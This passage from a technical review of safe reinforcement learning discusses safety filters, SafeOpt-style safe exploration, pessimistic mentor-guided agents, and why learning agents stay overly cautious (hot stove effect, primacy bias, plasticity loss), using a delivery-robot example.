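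If the dynamics become more dangerous, the old filter permits actions that are no longer safe, and the guarantee of zero violations fails. Oh and colleagues state that a filter needs to be computed only once, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. The theorem does not cover how to detect that they have changed. Shields that learn or repair their models are meant to address this problem.

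A sudden change can also break the assumption about the starting state. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 7 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.7) and about 51 metres on ice (0.1). If it reaches the ice 20 metres from an obstacle, with no room to swerve, it has left the safe set even though it did nothing its filter should have blocked. Oh and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee safety from outside $\Omega^*$. The definition of a perfect filter does not cover these states, so the filter needs another rule for them. A relative threshold like that of Jansen and colleagues at least provides one, because it always permits the least dangerous action.

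A perfect filter also cannot exist unless complete safety is possible somewhere in the environment. If every route carried even a tiny risk of a fall, the delivery robot would have no guaranteed safe action, and $\Omega^*$ would be empty. Designers can avoid this by assuming that disturbances stay within some bound. A wider bound covers more of the rare events that could happen but makes the filter stricter.

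Approximate filters can block safe actions and permit unsafe ones. The value-based filter accepts an action only if the network's safety estimate reaches a chosen threshold. The researchers tried several thresholds on each task and kept the one that best combined high return with few violations, which was 0.4 for the goal task and 0.1 for the circle task. A designer cannot tune a real robot's filter this way if violations during testing are unacceptable.

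Even with a perfect filter, the theorem covers only what the agent eventually learns, and it still requires the agent to explore enough. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent that picked randomly among the permitted actions reached the goal in only 8% of episodes, so it had few successes to learn from. Oh and colleagues recommend using the most permissive filter. But when a system is too large to solve exactly, designers do not know the true safe set, so they cannot easily tell how many of the blocked actions are safe.

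## Extending the set of actions known to be safe

A designer who does not know all the safe actions can start with a small set known to be safe and let the agent add to it by experiment. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries a new action only if measurements of similar actions imply that it is safe. The agent becomes less cautious as it collects data, but it may never be able to try some safe actions, however long it experiments.

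### How SafeOpt certifies a new setting

SafeOpt picks one setting for a whole experiment, such as the gains of a drone's controller for one flight, instead of picking an action at every step. The original version defined safety as a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated safety from performance, so the problem becomes

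$$\max_{a \in A} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(a) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $f(a)$ is the performance of setting $a$, and each $g_i(a)$ is a safety margin, such as the drone's smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight. These functions are unknown in advance, and each experiment gives only noisy measurements of them. Like many methods that guarantee safety during training, the algorithm also needs a safe starting point, which a simulator or an engineer can often supply.

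The algorithm models each function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar values. For every setting, the model gives an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near past measurements and larger elsewhere. If $\beta$ is large enough, the interval $\mu \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$ contains the true value with high probability. For a safety margin, $l(a)$ denotes the lower end of this interval at setting $a$.

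The last ingredient is a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a margin can change per unit of distance between settings. SafeOpt certifies a new setting $a'$ if some setting $a$ that it has already certified satisfies

$$l(a) - L\,\lVert a - a' \rVert \ge 0$$

With several constraints, $a'$ must pass this test for each of them.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot uses SafeOpt to tune its walking speed. At 1 metre per second, the lower bound on the safety margin is 0.5, and the margin can change by at most 2 for each metre per second. The rule certifies speeds within $0.5/2 = 0.25$ of that speed, so the robot can try anything from 0.75 to 1.25. If a trial at 1.25 gives a lower bound of 0.3, the top certified speed rises to 1.40.

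SafeOpt chooses its next experiment from two groups of settings already certified as safe. The first contains settings that could still turn out to perform best, and the second contains those that could allow new settings to be certified if their safety margins turned out to be as high as the model allows. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest confidence interval in either group, which at first is usually one at the edge of the safe set.

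Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a real drone that had to move one metre sideways. They started from a stable but poor controller and allowed a range of gains, including some that were certain to cause a crash. In 30 flights, the algorithm never tried a setting below the safety threshold, and it found a controller that responded quickly and smoothly. When they tuned a second controller without a safety constraint, the algorithm eventually tried an unsafe setting.

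The flights did not follow the theory exactly. A good value for $L$ is hard to find, so the researchers certified settings directly from the Gaussian process. They also used an interval of two standard deviations, but the theory calls for one that widens as data accumulate. With normally distributed errors, the true margin lies below this interval about 2.3% of the time. If all 30 flights had been at the edge of the certified set, with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 50%. The real risk was lower because most flights were further inside. A designer who wants the theoretical guarantee has to accept wider intervals and slower progress.

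### Safe regions that SafeOpt never reaches

The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no experiment violates a constraint and, after a finite number of experiments, the best setting found is within $\epsilon$ of the best in the safely reachable set. This is the set that the certification rule would eventually cover, starting from the initial settings, if every margin were known to within $\epsilon$. The theorem requires that the initial settings are safe, that extreme measurement errors are rare, and that the true functions satisfy the model's smoothness assumptions. Halving $\epsilon$ at least quadruples the number of experiments in the bound.

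The safely reachable set can leave out most of the settings that are safe. Suppose the delivery robot shakes until it falls over at speeds between 1.5 and 1.6 metres per second, but walks steadily again above 1.6 and works best at 2. The margin is zero at 1.5, so it can be at most 0.2 at 1.4, and certifying 1.6 from there would take a margin of 0.4. More generally, at a distance $x$ below the gap, the margin is at most $2x$, but certifying the far side, which is $x + 0.1$ away, requires $2x + 0.2$. The robot therefore cannot certify the speeds above the gap from below, even with perfect measurements or a narrower gap.

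With two or more parameters to tune, the algorithm can sometimes go around an unsafe region. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) therefore defines the reachable set as the safe settings connected to the starting setting by a continuous path of safe settings.

The robot therefore never walks faster than 1.5 metres per second, even if its environment never changes. This is over-conservative if only the final setting has to be safe, because a speed of 2 metres per second satisfies the constraint and would earn more reward, but the robot will never discover this however much experience it gathers. If every trial has to be safe, the constraint makes the loss unavoidable, because the robot cannot safely take any measurement that would show that the higher speed is safe.

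The owner could solve the problem by supplying a second starting point, for example after testing the robot at 2 metres per second on a harness. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) describes GoSafe, a later variant with strategies for preventing crashes, as one of several methods that explore disconnected safe regions.

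Setting the Lipschitz constant $L$ too high can permanently keep the algorithm from reaching safe actions. Suppose the robot's speed can change only in steps of 0.1, and the margin dips to 0.3 at one speed before rising again. With $L = 2$, a margin of 0.3 certifies speeds up to 0.15 away, so the robot can continue to the next one. If the owner cautiously sets $L = 4$, the distance is only 0.075, which is less than one step, so the robot can never move past that speed. If $L$ is too low, the algorithm may certify unsafe speeds.

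### The ability to return

The drone's controller could use any certified setting on its next flight. An agent in a Markov decision process has less freedom, because it can test a state only by travelling there. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) and Turchetta and colleagues (2016) studied safe exploration in this setting, where the agent must also know a safe way back before it enters a new state.

Suppose the delivery robot can walk down a steep bank without falling but cannot climb back up. The ground at the bottom is flat and free of hazards, so a rule based only on the safety of each state would certify it, and the robot could get stuck there. To satisfy the return requirement, the robot needs a route back to its starting area that passes only through certified states.

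The return requirement is stricter than a reachability filter, which only has to ensure that the agent can stay safe from then on. If there were a charging station at the bottom of the bank, a reachability filter could let the robot go down, but a return requirement would not. A robot that must be able to return will never use a safe one-way passage, even if it leads somewhere better.

If the agent's movement is partly random, it can make its return likely but not certain, and a small risk of getting stranded on each outing adds up.

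### When old measurements lose force

SafeOpt assumes that the functions never change. In the version with the full guarantee, each new confidence interval can only narrow the previous one, so the certified set never shrinks. If conditions get worse, settings that have become unsafe stay certified. If conditions improve, old measurements of a small safety margin still count against settings that are now safe.

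TVSafeOpt, which Li and colleagues developed, adds time to the Gaussian process, so a measurement says less about the present as it gets older. In one of their tests, the model assumed that a setting's safety margin now had a correlation of 0.61 with its margin 15 steps earlier, 0.14 after 30 steps and 0.01 after 45. The designer also supplies $L_t$, the most that any margin can change in one time step, and the certification rule becomes

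$$l_t(a) - L\,\lVert a - a' \rVert - L_t \ge 0$$

If the delivery robot's margins can change by 0.1 a day, a lower bound of 0.5 at 1 metre per second certifies speeds within 0.2 metres per second of that speed, rather than 0.25. Without new measurements, the bound can fall by 0.1 a day, so by the fifth day even 1 metre per second may no longer be certified.

The certified set can even become empty, in which case the algorithm stops. Li and colleagues point out that this can happen either because no safe setting remains or because the added margin has excluded settings that are still safe.

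They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified setting is safe at every time step, provided that the assumed limits on the rate of change hold and that assumptions like those of SafeOpt are met. Their performance guarantee is much weaker. It applies only once the functions stop changing, and it compares the algorithm with the best setting the algorithm could certify after subtracting from every margin all the change that the limits allowed. If margins could change by 0.01 a step for 100 steps, the amount subtracted is 1. If no starting setting has a margin above 1, the theorem guarantees only a result about as good as the best starting setting.

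In one comparison of TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt, the safe region was a disc of radius 1 that moved back and forth over a distance of 1 every 50 steps. Both algorithms started from the same safe point, which was outside the disc at steps 30 and 170. SafeOpt kept treating the point as safe. At the three times Li and colleagues plotted, SafeOpt's certified sets extended beyond the truly safe region, while TVSafeOpt's stayed inside it. TVSafeOpt also had 77% less regret, the total reward lost relative to the best safe choice at each step.

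The results were less favourable in a simulation of three gas compressors that had to meet a changing demand with as little power as possible. TVSafeOpt certified 74% fewer unsafe decisions as safe than SafeOpt did, but its sets covered 40% less of the truly safe region and its regret was 75% higher. Some of SafeOpt's advantage in regret may have come from unsafe decisions. The smaller coverage is clearer evidence that TVSafeOpt was over-conservative, because its sets left out decisions that were safe.

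Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), developed by Holzapfel and colleagues, can be used without knowing how fast conditions can change. It runs SafeOpt and compares each new measurement with the model's prediction. If the difference is larger than noise and uncertainty can plausibly explain, ETSO discards the old data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again.

Its safety guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The backup controller must be safe under all conditions, the trigger must detect every change that matters, and the setting in use when the change happens must not cause a failure before the algorithm can react. Li and colleagues warn that the trigger may miss changes.

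Holzapfel and colleagues tested ETSO on a small quadcopter flying a figure of eight. Partway through, they weakened the controller that keeps the quadcopter level. In simulation, a version of SafeOpt that kept exploring crashed in all 50 runs after the change. A version that had stopped exploring and settled on one controller never crashed, and neither did ETSO. On real hardware, each SafeOpt version crashed twice in ten runs, and ETSO did not crash. The hardware evidence is weak, because a method with a true crash rate of 20% would complete ten runs without crashing 11% of the time.

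The trigger responds to results that are better than expected as well as worse, so it could also end caution that is no longer needed. But it can detect only changes that affect results at the current setting. If the delivery robot has settled on a speed so low that ice makes no difference, its measurements will look the same after the thaw, and the trigger will not reset anything.

### Agents that must try everything

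SafeOpt stays safe by assuming that margins change smoothly and by never exploring beyond a gap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that assume almost nothing about their environment and never stop looking for something better. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption.

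In their setting, the environment can follow any probabilities that a computer program could calculate. It can depend on everything that has happened so far, and it never restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value $V$ of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards, so a value of 1 means the maximum reward forever. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$,

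$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history so far and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value available from that point on. An agent in an inescapable trap can satisfy this condition, because no policy could do better from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that an agent satisfying the condition can exist if it plans over a bounded horizon.

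The main theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or make it inaccessible. An event stays accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

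The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying every course of action. If it stopped after trying one $n$ times, its experience would also fit an environment in which the next attempt leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent has to be asymptotically optimal in that environment too, so it cannot stop. If each attempt carries even a small fixed chance of destroying the agent, enough attempts make its destruction nearly certain.

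A second theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, for which only the average shortfall over time has to approach zero. With these agents, an event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning the agent may still get opportunities to cause it, but the share of time in which it has them approaches zero.

Neither theorem gives a time by which the destruction must happen, so an agent could operate for a very long time first. "Incapacitated" can also be misleading, because if someone permanently fenced off the only cliff that could destroy a robot, its destruction would become inaccessible even though it had lost nothing it needed. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for unusual reasons, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

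The theorems do not apply to SafeOpt, which rules out many environments by assuming a limit on how fast margins can change. They also do not apply to AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this step will never come. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the expected value of another attempt is below 0.46, so it does better to take the certain 0.5. It will never try the second action again. If that action starts giving 1 at step 150, the agent will get only half the available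 reward from then on, even though each of its decisions is right given what it believes.

### Relying on a mentor

An agent can avoid dangerous exploration by leaving it to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. The proofs assume that Mentee's set of possible models includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Mentee may still destroy itself with an action it wrongly expects to be good, so the proofs do not show that it is safe.

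Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a small grid world where an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The comparison with those three agents is uneven because only Mentee had help from a mentor who knew where the traps were.

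Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add a safety guarantee. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has kept. Suppose that in July the delivery robot gives a 90% probability to a model in which the short route is clear, 6% to one in which it is still icy and 4% to one in which it leads to a drop that would destroy the robot. At $\beta = 0.95$, the robot considers only the first two models. At $\beta = 0.97$, it considers all three, and the possible drop keeps it on the long route.

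The agent asks the mentor to act when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. It also tends to ask when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent's own worst-case value. As with Mentee, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

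$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability that the agent gives to the true environment. The constant $c_E$ is the relative prior probability of an alternative environment that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until $E$ happens, both environments predict the same observations, so no data can count against the alternative. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore continues to expect no further reward if it causes $E$. The designers do not have to describe $E$, but a program must be able to recognise it within limits on computing time and memory that depend on the agent's set of models.

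The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.999999$. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act alone at first could raise $w(\mu)$ considerably. However, they do not offer a practical algorithm, and their agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models.

The guarantee also covers only the first time something happens. Once the mentor has fallen on the ice, the theorem no longer covers later falls by the robot. Until an event has happened, the guarantee applies to useful events as well as harmful ones. By a corollary, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 1 as $\beta$ does. If the mentor always uses the long route, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably do the same every summer and still satisfy the guarantee that it earns at least as much as the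 mentor.

The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor already takes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5. The agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run, however high $\beta$ is. A mentor who took the short route on half of all summer trips could therefore give the robot enough precedent to take it more often.

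## Why excessive caution persists

Some agents stay too cautious because they have no evidence that a danger is small or gone, and others because their neural networks have become too inflexible to learn from the evidence they have. Either problem can prolong the caution that particular methods produce, for example when a Lagrange multiplier decays slowly or SafeOpt never reaches a safe region. New data about the avoided action would correct an agent that lacks evidence but might do little for one that cannot learn from the data it already has.

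### The hot stove effect

An agent that overrates an action keeps choosing it and lowers its estimate when the results are worse than expected. If it underrates an action, it stops choosing it and gets no further results that could correct the estimate. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. The paper shows that learning from experience is biased against risky and unfamiliar options, so a learner can appear risk-averse without having a preference for avoiding risk.

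Suppose an agent abandons an action for good after one failure, and the true risk of failure is 10%. The chance of five successes in a row is $0.9^5 = 0.59$, so 41% of agents give up within five trials. An agent that fails on its first trial has a recorded failure rate of 100%, and one that fails on its fifth has a rate of 20%. The other 59% have a rate of zero. The average recorded rate is 20%, twice the true risk. If every agent had to complete all five trials, the average would be 10%.

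This gets worse over time. By the twentieth trial 88% of the agents have given up, and in the long run all of them do, with an average recorded failure rate of 26%. The error comes from the decision to stop collecting data after a bad result, not from the agents' calculations, which are correct.

### Trying an action less often

After one failure, most reinforcement learning agents choose an action less often rather than abandoning it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proved that this is enough to produce the bias. In the paper's main example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if the average is negative, and then averages all the payoffs. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% are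 negative.

A bad start affects the average more than a good one because less data follows it. Suppose each payoff has an expected value of zero. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more draws bring the expected average down to $2/12 = 0.17$. If the first two average −1 and only one more draw follows, the expected average is $-2/3 = -0.67$. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the error after the bad one is four times as large.

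For $k$ initial draws, followed by $h$ more after a good start or $l$ more after a bad one, the bias is

$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bias disappears when $h = l$, and it grows in proportion to $\sigma$, so options with variable results suffer most. A modest minimum of further trials helps a lot. If the learner in the example drew five more payoffs after a bad start instead of one, the bias would shrink from 0.141 to 0.034.

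Better statistical methods only partly solve the problem. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over an option's possible values and accounts for the amount of data when it updates. If its starting distribution is accurate, its estimates are correct on average across all the options it might face. But most such learners still end up with a low estimate. In Denrell's simulations, half of the options had a negative true value, but 53% to 58% of learners finished with a negative estimate, depending on how noisy the payoffs were. Negative estimates were more common than positive ones but less extreme, because they were based on fewer observations.

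Denrell notes that the bias disappears as the number of samples grows. The over-conservatism is therefore temporary for an agent that keeps trying the action, though it may last a long time. If the delivery robot took the short route on one trip in a thousand, it would need about 100,000 trips to collect 100 new observations.

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, found a related bias in an agent that never stops exploring. The agent uses ε-greedy, a common rule that usually picks the action with the best average reward so far but picks at random with probability $\varepsilon$. One action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives a random reward that averages 0. Although $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero slowly enough that the agent tries both actions infinitely often, the probability that it picks the risky action tends to zero.

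Excessive caution persists because the risky action's average stays negative for longer than it stays positive. While the average is positive, an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ takes the action on 99% of steps, so bad luck soon lowers the average. Once the average is negative, the agent takes the action on only 1% of steps. A negative period therefore lasts about 99 times as long as a positive period in which the agent takes the action the same number of times.

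This is weaker evidence for permanent conservatism than it may seem, because the two actions are equally good and the agent loses no reward by avoiding the risky one. When the risky action is strictly better, Haupt and Narayanan find only a temporary bias.

They also prove that two corrections remove the preference, at least under their assumptions. One gives more weight to results from actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. The other adds a bonus to the estimate for each action:

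$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action and $\rho$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\rho = 1$, after 1,000 steps an action tried ten times gets a bonus of 0.83, and one tried 990 times gets 0.08.

Safe reinforcement learning can't simply adopt this bonus, because it draws the agent towards the actions it knows least about. Conservative safety critics instead raise the estimated danger of unfamiliar actions. Removing that pessimism to correct the hot stove effect also removes the protection against hazards the agent has not yet met. Denrell and March saw a similar trade-off in a more general setting, where slower or less precise learning makes a learner less likely to reject a good option too early but more likely to persist with a bad one.

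### Primacy bias

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) describes agents that collect useful evidence but fail to learn from it. It defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. A network overfits when it matches the chance patterns in a small dataset so closely that it does badly on other data.

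Many algorithms are prone to this because they store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Early records have been in the buffer longer, so the agent trains on them more often. If an agent drew one record at random after each of a million steps, it would train on the record from step 100 about nine times on average, and on the record from step 500,000 about 0.7 times.

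To see how bad the problem could get, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let it collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, it had still not recovered. No practical system would train this way, but an agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, also performed poorly on the same task.

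The researchers then gave the failing agent's data to a new agent with freshly initialised networks. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The data was therefore good enough to learn from, so missing evidence was not the main cause of the first agent's failure.

One remedy is to reset some or all of an agent's network layers to random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The agent performs badly for a short time after each reset, then relearns from its stored experience. In a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised the typical score of one algorithm from 501 to 656 and of another from 569 to 762. Emptying the buffer as well badly hurt performance.

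None of these tasks had a safety constraint, and primacy bias does not have to produce caution. An agent could just as easily overfit to a lucky early run and remain reckless. The bias prolongs excessive caution only if the early experiences were bad.

### Loss of plasticity

Primacy bias belongs to a wider family of problems called loss of plasticity, where plasticity is a network's ability to fit new data. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) define the loss as how much larger a previously trained network's final error is than that of a new network with random weights, after both are trained on the current task.

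A network can lose plasticity, its ability to learn from new data, even if the environment never changes. As an agent's policy improves, it visits different states and revises its estimates of future reward, so the network's training targets keep changing. Frequent updates on the same data make the problem worse. Typical symptoms include very large weights and units that no longer respond to their inputs. Klein and colleagues also link plasticity loss to insufficient exploration, so an inflexible agent may also gather too little evidence.

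In their survey of more than 50 remedies, general techniques from other areas of machine learning, such as methods that keep a network's weights or internal signals within a normal range, often worked better than remedies designed for this problem. But Nikishin and colleagues found that resets overcame primacy bias in cases where two common general techniques, weight penalties and dropout, did not.

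The definition covers only the latest task. A network could therefore score perfectly on plasticity after forgetting every hazard it had learned about earlier.

### Early penalties in safe reinforcement learning

Mani and colleagues argue that safety penalties make primacy bias more damaging. An agent that receives heavy penalties early in training overestimates risk and explores less, so it collects too little data to correct the overestimate. In this account, inflexible learning and the lack of data reinforce each other.

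The main example is the agent that moved back and forth on the grid island. It used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action from an image of the grid. Each episode used one of four maps, chosen at random, so the agent could not simply memorise a route. After early penalties for stepping into the water, its estimates became low everywhere, even far from the water. The agent could not stand still, so moving back and forth was the closest it could get to doing nothing.

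Once the agent's input included the distance to the water, its estimates became low beside the water and high further away. This input let the agent apply what it had learned from a fall only to dangerous squares.

Most agents have no such measurement, so Mani and colleagues train a steps-to-cost model to supply a substitute. At the end of each episode, the method labels every state with the number of steps the agent took from there to an unsafe state. If the agent stayed safe, the label is the maximum horizon $H_s$. A neural network $S$ learns to predict the distribution of these labels by minimising

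$$-\sum_{t=1}^{H_s} \mathbb{1}[\delta(s)=t]\,\log S_t(s)$$

where $\delta(s)$ is the label for state $s$ and $S_t(s)$ is the predicted probability that an unsafe state is $t$ steps away. The policy then receives this prediction along with its usual input. At the icy corner in winter, for example, the delivery robot's model would predict a 30% chance of a fall on the next step and a 70% chance of no fall within the horizon. The model neither blocks actions nor adds a penalty. It only gives the policy a clearer description of where it is.

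The researchers added the model to several existing algorithms and ran each version with five random seeds. The table compares CPO with and without the model on four simulated tasks. In the pen task, a robotic hand has to turn a pen without dropping it. The costs cover all of training.

| | CPO | CPO with steps-to-cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: success rate | 0.088 | 0.47 |
| Driving: total cost | 2,715 | 1,997 |
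| Pen: return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Pen: failures | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Point Goal: return | 6.25 | 11.63 |
| Point Goal: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Point Button: return | 0.91 | 2.21 |
| Point Button: cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 |

The model improved both reward and safety on every task, so the gains did not come from accepting more risk. The size of the gain on the driving task is uncertain, because the success rate of 0.47 has a reported spread of ±0.34.

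It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reducing over-conservatism. Ordinary CPO succeeded on fewer than one drive in ten, but it had a higher total cost, and in this task every cost comes from a collision. An overly cautious driver should have had fewer collisions. The steps-to-cost model may have helped mainly because it made the task easier to learn.

A second experiment on the pen task shows excessive caution more clearly. Dropping the pen costs 1 and can happen at most once per episode, so the cost limit is the share of episodes in which the hand may drop it. Mani and colleagues trained CPO with progressively lower limits. The hand dropped the pen less often but also did worse at the task, and at a limit of 0.01 it learned not to move.

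Mani and colleagues attribute this to penalties early in training. CPO learns from data its current policy has just collected, so an ageing replay buffer can't be the explanation. Missing evidence may be a better explanation, since a policy that keeps the hand still collects no data on how to turn the pen safely. The result also fits Kanwar and colleagues' account of how CPO gets stuck at very low cost. Some of the lost reward may be unavoidable under the constraint, because the experiment does not establish that any policy can turn the pen and drop it in fewer than 1% of episodes.

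None of the experiments removed a hazard after the agent had learned to avoid it. They are evidence that caution persists in an unchanged environment, but they do not test whether it outlasts the danger that caused it.

The closest test they ran was a transfer between two tasks with hazards in different places. They trained a steps-to-cost model on Point Button, then used it without further updates for an agent learning Point Goal. The old model sped up learning, but a model trained from scratch on Point Goal led to better final performance. Updating the old model on the new task closed the gap, but this depends on the agent visiting the places where the hazards have changed.

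### Resets under safety constraints

When Mani and colleagues tried resets on their DQN agent, it had many more failures during training and didn't perform much better. This suggests that overfitting wasn't the only cause of its caution. A reset agent has to relearn what is dangerous and may act badly in the meantime. The replay buffer probably didn't help much, because an agent that spends most of its time near the start has few records of how to reach the goal. Nikishin and colleagues' failing agent, by contrast, had collected data good enough to learn from.

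*Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) makes resets safer by training several agents together and resetting them one at a time. At each step, every agent proposes an action. The agent that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value of each proposal, and the method usually picks one with a high estimate. The method therefore rarely picks a newly reset agent's proposals until that agent has had time to learn.

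Kim and colleagues applied this to an algorithm that limits the expected cost of the worst outcomes. They report higher reward than the methods they compared it with, and fewer constraint violations than with ordinary resets. But the method can be slow to correct an agent that is already too cautious, because it uses the oldest networks to evaluate the newest agents' actions. If the oldest networks wrongly give the short route a low value, the method will seldom choose that route when a new agent proposes it. The wrong estimate loses its influence as the method resets the older agents in turn, provided the shared buffer contains evidence against it.

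### When it is right not to check

Persistent avoidance is sometimes reasonable. Denrell points out that it makes little sense to keep sampling an option that early trials have shown to be much worse than the alternatives. An agent should retest a danger only if the possible gain outweighs the harm the test might cause.

Suppose the delivery robot has avoided the short route since winter and has 1,000 trips left. There is a 20% chance that the ice has gone for good. The owner is considering a test of ten short trips, which the robot will complete whatever happens. To keep the calculation simple, assume that:

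- the robot carries no parcels during the test, so those ten trips earn nothing
- the test shows for certain whether the ice has gone
- a thawed route causes no falls
- each fall has the same cost $F$, in units of reward, and no other limit on falls applies.

If the ice has gone, the robot earns an extra 4 on each of the remaining 990 trips. The test itself gives up ten rewards of 6. If the ice is still there, the robot falls three times on average, which makes $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ expected falls. The test pays if

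$$0.2 \times 990 \times 4 - 60 > 2.4F$$

which means that a fall must cost less than about 300, or the reward from 50 long trips. If a fall costs more than that, the robot should stay on the long route, even though there is a one-in-five chance that it is avoiding a danger that no longer exists.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends heavily on the assumptions. With only 100 trips left, it would be worthwhile only if the loss from a fall were less than 5. Including the 1% risk of a fall on a thawed route lowers the original threshold from about 300 to 166. Ten trips without a fall would raise the chance that the ice has gone from 20% to 89%, so the robot might still be wrong to switch.

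If the robot stopped the test at its first fall, it would fall at most once on an icy route instead of an average of three times, and under the original assumptions the threshold would rise to about 980. But at the real summer risk of 1%, this rule would also have a 10% chance of ending the test on a route that had thawed, which is another example of the hot stove effect.

The delivery robot's budget gives little reason to refuse the test. An average of 0.05 falls per trip allows 50 falls over 1,000 trips, and the full test would use about three of them if the ice were still there. The break-even penalty in winter, 13.33 per fall, is also far below 300. A separate limit on each trip would rule out the test, as would a hazard that could destroy the robot or injure someone.

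In *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, Ameloot (2016) argues for permanent avoidance when a danger comes and goes. In his example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action alternates between equally long stretches of 5 and −10. He simulated Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with a fixed learning rate and stretches of 800 trials. Its estimate for the risky action kept swinging between the two rewards, so the agent never settled on avoiding it. The risky action averages −2.5 in the long run, so permanent avoidance is better for an agent that can't tell which stretch it is in.

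Ameloot's alternative, A-learning, marks an action as dangerous after a single bad signal and gives it "no second chance". It also marks actions that lead to situations where no unmarked action remains. If some set of actions avoids every bad signal forever, A-learning never marks any of them. However, Ameloot counts an agent as optimal if it eventually avoids all bad signals, whatever reward it gives up, so an agent can't be over-conservative under this definition. Like Shperberg and colleagues' mask, A-learning is a poor fit for hazards that depend on chance.

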